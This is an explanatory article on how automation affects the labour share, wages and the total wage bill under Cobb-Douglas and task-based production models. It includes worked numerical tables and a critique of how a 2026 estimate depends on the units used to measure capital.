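# How automation changes the labour share, wages and the total wage bill under Cobb-Douglas production

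## Cobb-Douglas production, the labour share and the wage bill

The Cobb-Douglas production function is a formula that relates the output of a firm, an industry or a whole economy to the capital and labour used to produce it. Economists use it to study growth, wages and the division of income between workers and the owners of capital. Under this formula, when firms compete, workers as a group receive a fixed fraction of output, however much capital there is and however productive it becomes. Automation can therefore lower their total pay only by lowering output or by changing something that the simplest version of the formula holds constant.

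### The function and what it pays

The function is

Y = Z K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. Z is productivity, which scales output for any given inputs, and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Labour is measured in efficiency units, which adjust work for the worker's productivity, so a more skilled worker supplies more units per hour. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, gives a low-skilled worker 0.75 units and a high-skilled worker 1.25.

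The two exponents add up to one, so the function has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling only one of them less than doubles output, because each unit of that input then has less of the other to work with.

To get from output to pay, economists add an assumption about markets. Under competition no single firm can influence wages or prices, and each firm hires labour up to the point where one more unit adds to output exactly what it costs. The wage per efficiency unit, w, then equals the derivative of output with respect to labour:

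w = ∂Y/∂L = (1−α) Z K^α L^(−α) = (1−α) Y/L

Multiplying both sides by L gives total pay, wL = (1−α)Y. Dividing by Y gives the labour share, s, the fraction of output that goes to human work:

s = wL/Y = 1−α

The quantities of capital and labour have dropped out, and so has productivity. The same steps work for capital, whose rental price, R, is the cost of using one unit for a given period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has to estimate this price because firms mostly own their capital. Under competition R = αY/K, so capital receives αY, and the payments to capital and labour add up to total output.

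It may seem odd that labour's fraction stays put when the amount of labour changes. Suppose L rises by 1 per cent. Output rises by about (1−α) per cent, and the wage falls by about α per cent, since each unit of labour now has less capital to work with. Total pay therefore rises by (1−α) per cent, exactly in step with output. Economists express this offset through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another as relative prices change. Under Cobb-Douglas it equals 1: if the wage rises by 1 per cent relative to the rental price, firms use 1 per cent more capital per unit of labour, and the ratio of their spending on the two does not move. (Most estimates of the elasticity are lower than that, which changes several results.)

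This example uses Bayraktar's value of α = 0.36, with Z = 1, 100 units of capital and 100 workers who each supply one efficiency unit. Output is 100, of which workers receive 64 and capital 36. The table shows the effect of doubling one quantity at a time.

| | Start | Capital doubles | Number of workers doubles | Each worker's productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 128.3 | 155.8 | 155.8 |
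| Labour share | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Wage per efficiency unit | 0.640 | 0.821 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Average pay per worker | 0.640 | 0.821 | 0.499 | 0.997 |
| Wage bill | 64 | 82.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

### Where the function came from

In spring 1927 the economist Paul Douglas, then lecturing at Amherst College, plotted employment, fixed capital and output in US manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on a logarithmic scale. Capital had grown fastest and employment slowest. The output curve lay between them, a quarter to a third of the way up from the employment curve. Douglas asked Charles Cobb, a mathematician at the college, for a function that could measure each input's contribution, and they fitted the function Cobb suggested using least squares. The estimated exponent on labour was about 0.75. Separate income studies put labour's share of value added in manufacturing at 74.1 per cent for 1909–19,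 and Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, described the match as an almost precise coincidence.

The formula predates Cobb and Douglas. Humphrey (1997), in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*, traces it to Johann Heinrich von Thünen and Knut Wicksell. Biddle (2012), in *Retrospectives*, explains that Cobb and Douglas added the regression, using the function to estimate the relationship between inputs and output from data.

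Economists at first disliked the result. By Douglas's account, some thought the study belonged in the waste basket. By the late 1940s, Douglas had about 3,500 observations from the United States and other countries. His later studies no longer required the exponents to add up to one, but their sum was still very close to one, with labour at about 0.65 and capital at about 0.35. Revised income statistics had meanwhile lowered the measured labour share to roughly 65 per cent, in line with labour's exponent.

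The function was appealing partly because taking logarithms turns it into a linear equation. It also accounted for why labour's share of income seemed hardly to move, which had puzzled economists because production techniques had changed enormously and capital per head had grown. In a 1939 passage that the Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes in *Estimating the US labor share* (2017), John Maynard Keynes called this stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. But the US labour share drifted down in the later twentieth century and fell faster after 2000.

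The good statistical fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Output always equals the sum of what labour and capital receive, Y = wL + RK. If the labour share s happens to be constant over some period, for whatever reason, calculus turns that accounting identity into

Y = C w^s R^(1−s) × K^(1−s) L^s

where C is a constant. This has the Cobb-Douglas form, with the terms in w and R standing where Z would be. Any economy with steady income shares can therefore produce data that fit the function well, even if its technology is quite different. So the constant share is best treated as an assumption about technology, one that a model of automation is free to keep or drop.

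### Four measures of how labour fares

Discussions of automation and "wages" often confuse four quantities. The labour share is a fraction of output. The wage per efficiency unit is a price. Average pay per worker is what a typical person takes home. The wage bill, B, is total pay for human work, which equals the wage per efficiency unit multiplied by the number of efficiency units that firms pay people for. In the table, all of L is paid human work, so B = wL.

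Output, the labour share, the wage per efficiency unit and the wage bill are identical in the last two columns of the table. But the wage bill is divided among 200 workers in the first case, where average pay falls by 22 per cent, and among 100 in the second, where it rises by 56 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the wage per efficiency unit would conclude that workers were worse off in both cases.

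Average pay can mislead too. Suppose ten people earn 1 each, four of them lose their jobs, and the other six get a rise to 1.25. Average pay among those still employed rises by a quarter, but the wage bill falls from 10 to 7.5.

Workers can earn different amounts even when there is a single w. Bayraktar notes that the wage in his model is a price per efficiency unit, so pay differs because people supply different numbers of units. At w = 0.64, a worker who supplies 0.75 units earns 0.48 and one who supplies 1.25 units earns 0.80. The productivity accounts described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods* make a roughly similar adjustment by counting changes in the composition of the workforce separately from changes in hours.

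The labour share does not measure inequality between workers. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges, it puts a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage into the same total. Its level also depends on the definition. The agency's headline measure covers the nonfarm business sector and includes an estimate for the self-employed, whom it assumes to earn as much per hour as employees. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the figure on this measure. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) instead divides employee compensation by gross domestic income and reports 49.6 per cent for the third quarter. The 64 per cent in the worked example is closer to the US share of the early 1970s than to either of these figures.

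### The identity for the wage bill

Since the labour share is the wage bill divided by output, the wage bill is the labour share multiplied by output, B = sY. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log wage bill = log labour share + log output

The wage bill equals the labour share times output by definition, under any production function and any degree of competition. For small changes, the percentage change in the wage bill is therefore roughly the percentage change in the labour share plus the percentage change in output.

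A falling labour share is therefore compatible with a rising wage bill. If the share falls from 64 to 60 per cent while output grows from 100 to 110, the wage bill rises from 64 to 66. If output grows only to 105, the wage bill falls to 63. Output must grow by about 6.7 per cent to keep the wage bill unchanged (0.64/0.60 = 1.067). In every model of automation, the same comparison between the loss of share and the gain in output determines whether the wage bill rises.

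Subtracting the log of labour from both sides gives an equation for the wage rate: log wage = log labour share + log output per unit of labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses this equation to show that any gap automation opens between labour productivity and the real wage equals the decline in the labour share. In published statistics, the gap and the decline match less closely, because agencies often adjust pay for inflation with a consumer price index and output with a different index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that this difference in indexes accounted for nearly all of the US gap between productivity and hourly pay that opened from the early 1970s to the end of the century. The labour share contributed more after 2000.

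Under Cobb-Douglas with a fixed α, the labour share is constant, so the wage bill rises and falls in proportion to output.

### Why better inputs cannot lower the wage bill

One natural way to model automation in this framework is as an improvement in an input. Economists call such technology factor-augmenting because it has the same effect as having more of the input. A robot that welds twice as fast counts as two robots. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) list several economists, including William Nordhaus, who represent automation as more productive or cheaper capital, and one, James Bessen, who represents it mostly as more productive labour.

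Let A_K be the productivity of capital and A_L the productivity of labour, and let L now count workers before any adjustment for that productivity. The function becomes

Y = Z (A_K K)^α (A_L L)^(1−α) = [Z A_K^α A_L^(1−α)] K^α L^(1−α)

Under Cobb-Douglas, improvements in capital and labour can both be factored out of the brackets and combined with Z. They are therefore the same kind of change as a general rise in productivity, differing only in size. All three raise output without changing the exponents, so the labour share stays at 1−α and the wage bill rises with output. With α = 0.36, a 1 per cent increase in the quantity or productivity of capital raises the wage bill by 0.36 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in the productivity of labour raises it by 0.64 per cent.

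Acemoglu and Restrepo reach the same result from formulas that hold for any production function with constant returns. A 1 per cent improvement in capital changes the labour share by the capital share multiplied by (1/elasticity of substitution − 1). An improvement in labour has the same effect with the sign reversed. Under Cobb-Douglas the elasticity is 1, so both effects are zero.

If the number of workers is fixed, average pay rises as well. The only measure that can fall is the wage per efficiency unit, because when each worker becomes more productive, there are more efficiency units and each is worth less. The last column of the table shows that workers more than offset this lower wage per unit by supplying more units.

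The argument depends on competition. If firms gain the power to charge prices above their costs, labour's share can fall below 1−α with no change in technology. That fall would come from market power, not automation. If automation is modelled with the factor-augmenting version of Cobb-Douglas, no choice of values for A_K, A_L or α can produce the outcome people worry about, in which output grows and the total wage bill shrinks.

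To allow for that outcome, a model must let automation do something other than multiply an input. Automation can change the exponent, as in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which sets labour's share equal to the fraction of tasks that capital has not taken over. Alternatively, the model can keep the exponent fixed and separate the work that production uses from the work that firms pay people to do, as Bayraktar does.

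## Why moving tasks to capital lowers the labour share

Models that let automation change labour's exponent usually divide production into tasks and treat the exponent as the fraction of tasks that people do. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use the example of a smartphone. A firm has to design it, make the chip, battery and screen, assemble the parts, check the result and sell it. A robot can take over the assembly while people carry on with the design. The money that used to pay assemblers then pays for the robot. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, moving 1 per cent of all tasks from people to capital lowers the labour share by exactly one percentage point.

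### From tasks to a production function

Economists often treat tasks as a continuum, with infinitely many tiny tasks numbered along a line from 0 to 1, so that the automated share of tasks, I, can take any value in that range. The idea is the same with 100 tasks, where machines do 36 of them when I = 0.36.

Let y(i) be the quantity of task i. Output is

log Y = ∫₀¹ log y(i) di

The logarithm of output is the average of the logarithms of the task quantities. This is a Cobb-Douglas function whose inputs are tasks, all with the same weight. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira, 2005) uses this form with an added productivity term.

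In the simplest version of the model, one unit of labour produces one unit of a task, and once the task is automated, one unit of capital can produce the same amount without labour. Treating capital and labour as perfect substitutes in this way is more plausible because the tasks are narrow. In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) argues that a welding robot is a perfect substitute for a person at welding car parts, though he accepts that some customers prefer dealing with a human to dealing with software.

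Under competition the price of a task, like the wage, equals the derivative of output, which here is p(i) = Y/y(i). Therefore

p(i) y(i) = Y

The right-hand side is the same for every task, so firms spend the same amount on each. Any 1 per cent of the tasks therefore receives 1 per cent of total spending.

Because spending is equal across tasks, labour is spread evenly over the tasks people do, and capital over the automated ones. A unit of any task that people do costs w, the wage per efficiency unit, so they all use the same quantity of labour. The L units of labour cover a fraction 1−I of the tasks, so each of those tasks uses L/(1−I) units. By the same reasoning, each automated task uses K/I units of capital.

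An even split also produces the most output. Suppose there were only two tasks, so that output depended on the product of their quantities. Splitting 30 workers 10 and 20 would give a product of 200, while splitting them 15 and 15 would give 225. The even split does better because an extra worker adds more to output in the understaffed task than in the overstaffed one.

Putting these quantities into the first equation gives

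log Y = I log(K/I) + (1−I) log(L/(1−I))

and taking the logarithms away,

Y = (K/I)^I (L/(1−I))^(1−I)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function with α = I. Each input's exponent and denominator both equal the number of tasks it performs. When I rises, the same capital is spread over more tasks and the same workers over fewer.

The labour share equals labour's exponent, as before, so

s = 1−I

The table uses 100 units of capital and 100 of labour, as in the earlier example, and changes only the automated share of tasks.

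| Automated share of tasks, I | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in each automated task | 277.8 | 250.0 | 200.0 | 166.7 |
| Labour in each remaining task | 156.3 | 166.7 | 200.0 | 250.0 |
| Output | 192.2 | 196.0 | 200.0 | 196.0 |
| Labour share | 64% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Cost of a task with labour ÷ cost with capital | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Raising capital's share from 0.36 to 0.40 increases output by about 2 per cent, but output would have to rise by 6.7 per cent to keep the wage bill level.

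Published versions of the formula often leave out the denominators. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where A is productivity, and describe the omitted term as an unimportant constant. Omitting it is harmless while α is fixed, and the labour share is 1−α either way. But the term depends on I, so the shorter formula can't be used to work out how much output automation adds. With K = L = 100 and A unchanged, it gives an output of 100 at every level of automation, so the gain in the table disappears.

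Differences in how well people and machines do each task do not change the labour share. If workers are twice as productive at one task as at another, the first task has half the price and twice the quantity, so firms spend the same on both and labour stays evenly spread. The productivity differences only change the multiplier in front of the formula.

The assumption that each task uses only one input matters more. Construction workers use hammers, and robots need technicians. Suppose capital receives a fifth of the spending on tasks that people do, and labour receives a tenth of the spending on automated tasks. The labour share is then 0.8(1−I) + 0.1I, or 0.8 − 0.7I, and automating 1 per cent of tasks lowers it by 0.7 percentage points instead of a full point. Automation still lowers the labour share as long as automated tasks use relatively less labour than the tasks people do.

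### When a firm automates a task

A machine that can do a task affects the labour share only if firms use it. Since labour and capital are interchangeable within an automatable task, a firm simply compares costs. In the model of Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, one unit of labour is worth γ(i) units of capital in task i. Doing the task with labour costs w/γ(i) for every R that it costs with capital, where R is the rental price. A firm therefore automates the task if

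R < w/γ(i)

Tasks are ordered by γ(i), so people have their greatest advantage over machines in the high-numbered tasks, and capital takes over from the low end. Automation stops either because machines cannot do the next task or because they cannot do it cheaply enough. An invention that lets machines do more tasks lowers the labour share if technical ability is the limit, but changes nothing if cost is the limit, because firms already choose not to automate some tasks that machines could do.

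Zeira's 2005 model has the same rule but includes the cost of workers' tools. A firm switches to a machine when renting it costs no more than the workers and their tools. For example, if the machine takes 5 units of capital and the old method takes 1 unit of capital and 2 of labour, the firm switches when 5R ≤ R + 2w, that is, when the wage w is at least twice the rental price R. High wages therefore encourage automation. Because firms compare market prices, they can also automate too much. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that if labour market frictions hold the wage above the opportunity cost of labour, firms automate tasks that a social planner would have left to people.

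In the table, where γ(i) = 1 for every task, firms would stop automating at I = 0.50, because beyond that point labour is the cheaper input and automating more tasks would reduce output. Aghion and colleagues state that automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour, K/I > L/(1−I). This is equivalent to capital being cheaper than labour (w > R), because w/R equals the ratio of K/I to L/(1−I).

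So the automation that competitive firms choose raises output and lowers the labour share. The size of the cost saving affects only how much output rises. In the general formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive for the change in the labour share, the cost-saving term is zero when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces (they call this "so-so" automation) therefore lowers the labour share by as much as one that does the same job for a tenth of the price.

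### Zeira's model and the case for changing the exponents

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit the first model of this kind to David Champernowne, who in 1961 used tasks to explain where an aggregate production function comes from. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built the idea into a growth theory about the gap between rich and poor countries. In his model, inventions that save labour but need more capital are profitable only where productivity, and so the wage, is high. Only productive countries adopt them, which widens the original difference in output per head.

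Aghion and colleagues reduce Zeira's model to a product of tasks, Y = A X₁^α₁ X₂^α₂ … Xₙ^αₙ, with exponents that add up to one. The exponents can differ between tasks, and capital's overall exponent is the sum of those on the automated tasks. Automating a task that accounts for 5 per cent of spending therefore lowers labour's share by five percentage points, however many other tasks there are.

If machines keep taking over tasks and nothing else changes, the labour share falls towards zero. Aghion and colleagues object that the capital share was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, although automation had been going on since the Industrial Revolution. Nakamura and Zeira list the same implication as a shortcoming of the 1998 paper.

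Another possible complaint is that changing an exponent is an arbitrary way to represent a machine. Hernando Zuleta in 2008, and Pietro Peretto and John Seater in 2013, had let technology change the exponents directly. *Tasks at work* supplies a justification. Acemoglu and colleagues start from an economy in which only one input can do each task: some tasks belong to capital and the others each belong to a particular group of workers. As the elasticity between tasks approaches 1, output becomes

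Y = Z (K/I)^I (L₁/T₁)^T₁ (L₂/T₂)^T₂ …

where L₁ is the labour of the first group and T₁ is the fraction of tasks that belongs to it. With a single group this is the formula derived above, multiplied by Z. Automating some of the first group's tasks lowers T₁ and raises I by the same amount. Making any input better at the tasks it already does changes only Z. The authors' argument for going through tasks is that someone who adjusts the exponents by hand has no way of knowing in advance which to adjust, or by how much.

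Strictly speaking, automation breaks the assumption that only one input can do each task, because people could still do the newly automated tasks. The analysis is therefore limited to a small set of tasks in which capital is clearly cheaper, so that slight changes in wages do not shift those tasks back to people.

The result is less secure when firms are nearly indifferent between labour and capital for many tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an example by Joachim Hubmer and Restrepo in which firms can reassign every task as prices change. Tasks in this economy are harder to substitute for one another than under unit elasticity, yet total output still has the Cobb-Douglas form, with exponents that depend on how the productivity of each input varies across tasks. When the wage rises relative to the cost of capital, firms move tasks to capital, but the labour share does not change. The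 equation s = 1−I therefore requires unit elasticity between tasks, not just a Cobb-Douglas function for the whole economy.

### New tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that automation need not make the labour share vanish, because technology also creates work. Cranes replaced dock workers and railways replaced stagecoaches, but the same period brought new jobs for engineers, machinists, repairmen and conductors. "Management analyst" was a new job title in 1980 and "radiology technician" in 1990. The paper calls the resulting gain for labour the reinstatement effect. It is the reverse of the displacement effect. People do a larger fraction of tasks, so I falls and the labour share rises.

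In *The Race between Man and Machine*, new tasks replace old ones. The line of tasks always has length one, but it runs from N−1 to N, and progress pushes N upwards. Each new task enters at the top, where people do the work, and knocks out the lowest task, which a machine was doing. If capital does everything up to a point J, the automated share of tasks is I = J − (N−1), and so

s = 1−I = N−J

Automation raises J and new tasks raise N. The labour share stays constant when both rise by the same amount, because people then gain one task for each one they lose.

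This one-for-one condition depends on new tasks replacing automated ones. Nakamura and Zeira instead let new tasks add to the total, as do Acemoglu and colleagues in *Tasks at work*. With unit elasticity, the labour share is still the fraction of tasks that people do. If that share starts at 64 per cent and new tasks for people add 1 per cent to the total number of tasks, it rises only to 0.65/1.01, or 64.4 per cent, whereas replacing automated tasks would have raised it to 65 per cent. The share now stays constant if the number of automated tasks grows at the same percentage rate as the total. At I = 0.36, automating 36 old tasks for every 100 new ones cancels the gain.

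New tasks help labour only if people can do them more cheaply than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume they can. The economist Wassily Leontief thought machines might displace workers as engines had displaced horses, and Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. That could stop being true, and a new task that capital can do at lower cost from the start adds nothing to labour's share.

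Acemoglu and Restrepo use the adoption rule to explain why the creation of new tasks might keep pace with automation. In their model, a burst of automation lowers the cost of producing with labour relative to capital, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent tasks for people. The labour share can therefore return to its old level after a chance run of automation inventions. If automating has become permanently easier relative to inventing new tasks, the labour share settles at a lower level. If capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, there is too little incentive to create new tasks, and machines eventually perform every task.

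## When automation lowers the wage bill with a fixed capital stock

Moving a task from labour to capital lowers the labour share by the same amount whatever the cost saving, but a larger saving raises output more. If the capital stock and the number of workers are fixed, and people who lose one task move to another, automation therefore lowers the wage bill unless the saving is large enough. At a labour share of 60 per cent, the wage bill rises only if doing the task with labour costs more than about 5.3 times as much as doing it with capital.

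### The threshold

The cost saving, c, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a task's cost with labour to its cost with capital. If the two costs are equal, c is zero. A machine that halves the cost gives c = 0.69, and one that cuts it by 90 per cent gives c = 2.30.

Output in the task model is

log Y = I log(K/I) + (1−I) log(L/(1−I))

Differentiating with respect to I, with K and L constant, gives

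d log Y/dI = log(K/I) − log(L/(1−I)) = c

Two other terms, −1 and +1, cancel. The first arises because the newly automated task draws capital away from the other automated tasks, and the second because the workers it releases join the tasks that people still do. This leaves the log of w/R, which is the cost saving when people and machines are equally productive. If their productivity differs, the same steps give the cost saving on the next task to be automated.

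The labour share is s = 1−I, so

d log s/dI = −1/s

The wage bill is the labour share times output, and the two changes add up:

**d log B/dI = c − 1/s**

The term −1/s is the displacement effect. Workers lose tasks, crowd into the remaining ones and push down the price of their work. The term c is the productivity effect, which raises spending on every task, including those that people still do. The wage bill falls whenever c is less than 1/s. Since the amount of labour is fixed, the wage per efficiency unit changes by the same percentage as the wage bill.

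At s = 0.6, the threshold is c = 1/0.6 = 1.67. The cost ratio is then e^1.67 = 5.3, so the machine has to save 81 per cent of the cost of labour. The table gives the threshold for other labour shares.

| Labour share | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with labour ÷ cost with capital at the threshold | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 28.0 |
| Saving at the threshold | 71% | 76% | 81% | 86% | 92% | 96% |

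The threshold rises as the labour share falls because losing one percentage point takes away a larger fraction of a smaller share. Even when people do almost every task, labour has to cost 2.7 times as much as capital before automation raises their pay.

In the earlier example with 100 units each of capital and labour, the automated share of tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.40. Over that range, labour cost at most 1.78 times as much as capital, far below the threshold, and the wage bill fell from 123.0 to 117.6 while output grew by 2 per cent.

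The condition also holds when capital and labour together receive less than all of output. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses the same function for labour and AI capacity, but adds a fixed organisational input to production. It concludes that automation raises output and has an ambiguous effect on wages. If the AI capacity at work stays constant, the wage again rises only when c exceeds 1/s, where s is labour's share of all output. Suppose people do 60 per cent of the tasks and the organisational input receives 10 per cent of output. Labour's share is then 54 per cent, and the cost ratio at the threshold is 6.4, compared with 5.3 without the organisational input.

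### An economy with ten units of capital per worker

To see the whole path of wages, take an economy with ten units of capital for every worker. Each worker supplies one efficiency unit, and one unit of capital can do as much of any task as one worker. Output per worker is (10/I)^I × (1/(1−I))^(1−I). Multiplying by the labour share, 1−I, gives the wage:

w = [10(1−I)/I]^I

| Automated share of tasks, I | Labour share | Output per worker | Wage | Cost with labour ÷ cost with capital | Ratio at the threshold |
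|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 1.74 | 1.57 | 90.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 2.61 | 2.09 | 40.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 3.68 | 2.57 | 23.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 4.92 | 2.95 | 15.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 6.32 | 3.16 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.536 | 46.4% | 6.86 | 3.18 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 7.80 | 3.12 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 9.23 | 2.77 | 4.3 | 28.0 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 10.41 | 2.08 | 2.5 | 148 |
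| 0.90 | 10% | 10.99 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 22,026 |
| 0.909 | 9.1% | 11.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 59,874 |

The wage is highest when machines do about 54 per cent of tasks. Firms keep automating until machines do 91 per cent, because capital is the cheaper input up to that point. Each firm takes the wage and the rental price as given, and has no reason to consider how automation across the economy affects wages. As the share of tasks done by machines rises from 54 to 91 per cent, output per worker rises by 60 per cent and the wage falls by 69 per cent.

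As automation increases, the wage can rise to a peak and then fall back to where it began. If the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40 to about 66 per cent, the wage starts and ends at 2.95. Output per worker rises by 76 per cent, and all of the increase goes to the owners of capital, whose income per worker rises from 1.97 to 5.71.

When firms stop automating, the wage is 1. Workers would earn the same without machines, because each would produce one unit of output. At the point where automation stops, a machine and a worker are interchangeable and cost the same, so workers gain nothing from labour being scarce. Output equals the total number of workers and machines, or 11 per worker.

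Part of the reason for the fall is that a fixed stock of capital becomes scarce as it spreads over more tasks. The rental price rises from 0.20 when machines do 40 per cent of tasks to 1 when firms stop, which steadily reduces the saving from automating the next task. (If capital can grow in response to the higher rental price, the threshold is lower.)

An economy with more capital can automate further before wages start to fall. With one unit of capital per worker instead of ten, the wage peaks at a labour share of 78 per cent. With a hundred units, it peaks at 27.5 per cent. More productive machines have the same effect, because the peak depends on how much work the capital stock can do compared with the workforce.

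### So-so automation

Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* gives Acemoglu's example of so-so automation, the supermarket self-checkout. Scanning the goods is no more efficient than before, because customers do the work instead of paid staff. The shop saves a little on labour but has no reason to hire people for anything else.

With so-so automation, c in the threshold condition is close to zero, so almost nothing offsets the displacement effect. The table shows the approximate effect of automating 1 per cent of all tasks when the labour share is 60 per cent.

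| Saving compared with the cost of labour | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no change | −1.7% |
| 10% | +0.1% | −1.6% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| 81% | +1.7% | no change |
| 90% | +2.3% | +0.6% |
| 99% | +4.6% | +2.9% |

Automation that halves the cost of a task can lower total pay, but automation that makes the task almost free raises it, because the much larger output increases demand for all the work people still do. Very productive automation is therefore less likely than mediocre automation to lower the average wage. In both cases, the labour share falls by one percentage point, as every row shows, and the people who did the task may lose.

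The savings also depend on why firms had not already automated the task. If machines were too expensive, a small fall in their price leads firms to automate tasks where they save almost nothing, so the automation is necessarily so-so. If nobody knew how to build a suitable machine, labour may have been many times more expensive than the machine turns out to be, so its invention can produce a large saving at once.

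Machines can also improve at tasks they already do. This raises output without displacing anyone, and it can offset the losses from automating new tasks. In the economy with ten units of capital per worker, increasing the automated share of tasks from 0.40 to 0.70 lowers the wage from 2.95 to 2.77. If every machine also becomes twice as productive, the wage rises to 4.50 instead, though the labour share falls to 30 per cent in both cases.

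### Autor and Kausik's estimate

In the model, a decline in the labour share raises wages if the share is above the level that maximises wages, and lowers them if it is below. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the labour share is above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. If they are right, further automation would raise the average wage in all twelve.

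Their theorem generalises the hump-shaped curve in the example. They write output as Y(K, L, λ), where λ is the labour share, and assume competition and constant returns to scale. Output per unit of labour then depends only on λ and on capital per unit of labour, k = K/L. The wage is λ times output per unit of labour, so

log w = log λ + log Y(k, 1, λ)

Raising λ gives workers a larger fraction of output but may reduce output. At an interior peak the two effects cancel:

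λ = −1/(∂ log Y/∂λ)

The theorem shows that the wage-maximising labour share and the maximum wage depend only on k. It also shows that if an interior solution exists and log output is concave in λ at every such solution, the wage has a single peak, at a labour share strictly between 0 and 1. In the task model, ∂ log Y/∂λ = −c, so the wage peaks at λ = 1/c, the threshold derived above.

The proof assumes a fixed family of production functions. If machines become ten times as productive, the family changes, and the best labour share can fall from 46 to 27.5 per cent even if the number of machines per worker stays the same. The theorem also doesn't determine where an actual economy lies, so Autor and Kausik use data to estimate this.

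For the United States they use output, hours, capital, the labour share and total factor productivity (the part of output that the quantities of inputs do not explain) from 1954 to 2019. For the other countries the data start in 1995 and end in 2020 or 2021. They assume a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which need not equal 1, and approximate it around the Cobb-Douglas case. The equation they estimate is

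log(Y/(L A)) − (1−λ) log k = α₀ + ½ α₁ λ(1−λ)(log k)² + error

Here A is total factor productivity and α₁ is an estimate of (1−σ)/σ, which is zero under Cobb-Douglas. For the United States α₁ is 0.087, implying an elasticity σ of 0.92. For the other eleven countries together it is 0.392, implying an elasticity of 0.72. The standard error of that second estimate is 0.299, so those data cannot rule out Cobb-Douglas.

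The effect of the labour share on the wage then follows from

∂ log w/∂ log λ = 1 − λ log k [1 − (α₁/2)(1−2λ) log k]

The US estimate is −2.40, with a standard error of 0.040. A 1 per cent fall in the labour share, for example from 60 to 59.4 per cent of output, would therefore raise the average wage by 2.4 per cent. The estimated gain is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark.

Autor and Kausik attribute 15.7 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. The share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year. At an elasticity of 2.40, that decline would add about 0.24 percentage points to annual wage growth. In the other countries the share rose by an average of 0.06 per cent a year, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth by an amount equal to 6.1 per cent of the observed increase.

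They add that these conclusions apply when innovation or capital accumulation causes the labour share to fall. If it falls because firms have gained market power, the decline would lower wages directly. They also warn that the average wage can rise while some sectors suffer losses and inequality grows, since few people own much capital.

### The problem of units

The theorem is sound, but the estimate depends on the unit in which the data measure capital. The problem is easiest to see in the Cobb-Douglas case, where α₁ is zero and the wage equation becomes

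w = λ A k^(1−λ)

If A does not change with λ, the wage peaks at λ = 1/log k. But k is measured in dollars per hour, so the formula gives a different peak if capital is measured in thousands of dollars. The table shows the effect of lowering the labour share from 62 to 61 per cent in an economy with $180 of capital per hour worked.

| | Capital in dollars | Capital in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
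| k | 180 | 0.18 |
| log k | 5.19 | −1.71 |
| Wage-maximising labour share | 19% | 100% |
| Change in output | +5.3% | −1.7% |
| Change in the wage | +3.6% | −3.3% |

In the second column log k is negative, so the wage has no interior peak and always rises with the labour share. Both columns describe the same economy, but the calculated effect of the labour share on the wage changes sign between them.

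The columns differ because Autor and Kausik assume that A is independent of the other parameters. Dividing the capital figures by 1,000 leaves output unchanged only if A is multiplied by 1000^(1−λ). This multiplier is constant as long as λ is, but it rises by 7.2 per cent when λ falls from 0.62 to 0.61. That accounts for the whole gap between the columns, because a wage that has risen by 3.6 per cent is 7.2 per cent higher than one that has fallen by 3.3 per cent. A could be independent of λ with capital measured in dollars or in thousands of dollars, but not with both.

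Their US result appears to depend on measuring capital per hour worked in single dollars. A labour share of 0.62 and a log k of 5.2, or about $180 per hour, reproduce both the estimate of 2.40 and its standard error. An average of $180 is plausible for the period. According to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for United States*, the stock was $75.6 trillion in 2019, in 2021 prices. That is roughly $300 per hour for about 150 million employees working 1,700 hours a year, and the figure was lower in earlier decades.

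Re-estimating α₁ with capital in thousands of dollars would probably not restore the result. Getting back to 2.40 would require an α₁ of about 20, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.05. Estimates of this elasticity in the studies that Autor and Kausik cite range from 0.5 to 1.5.

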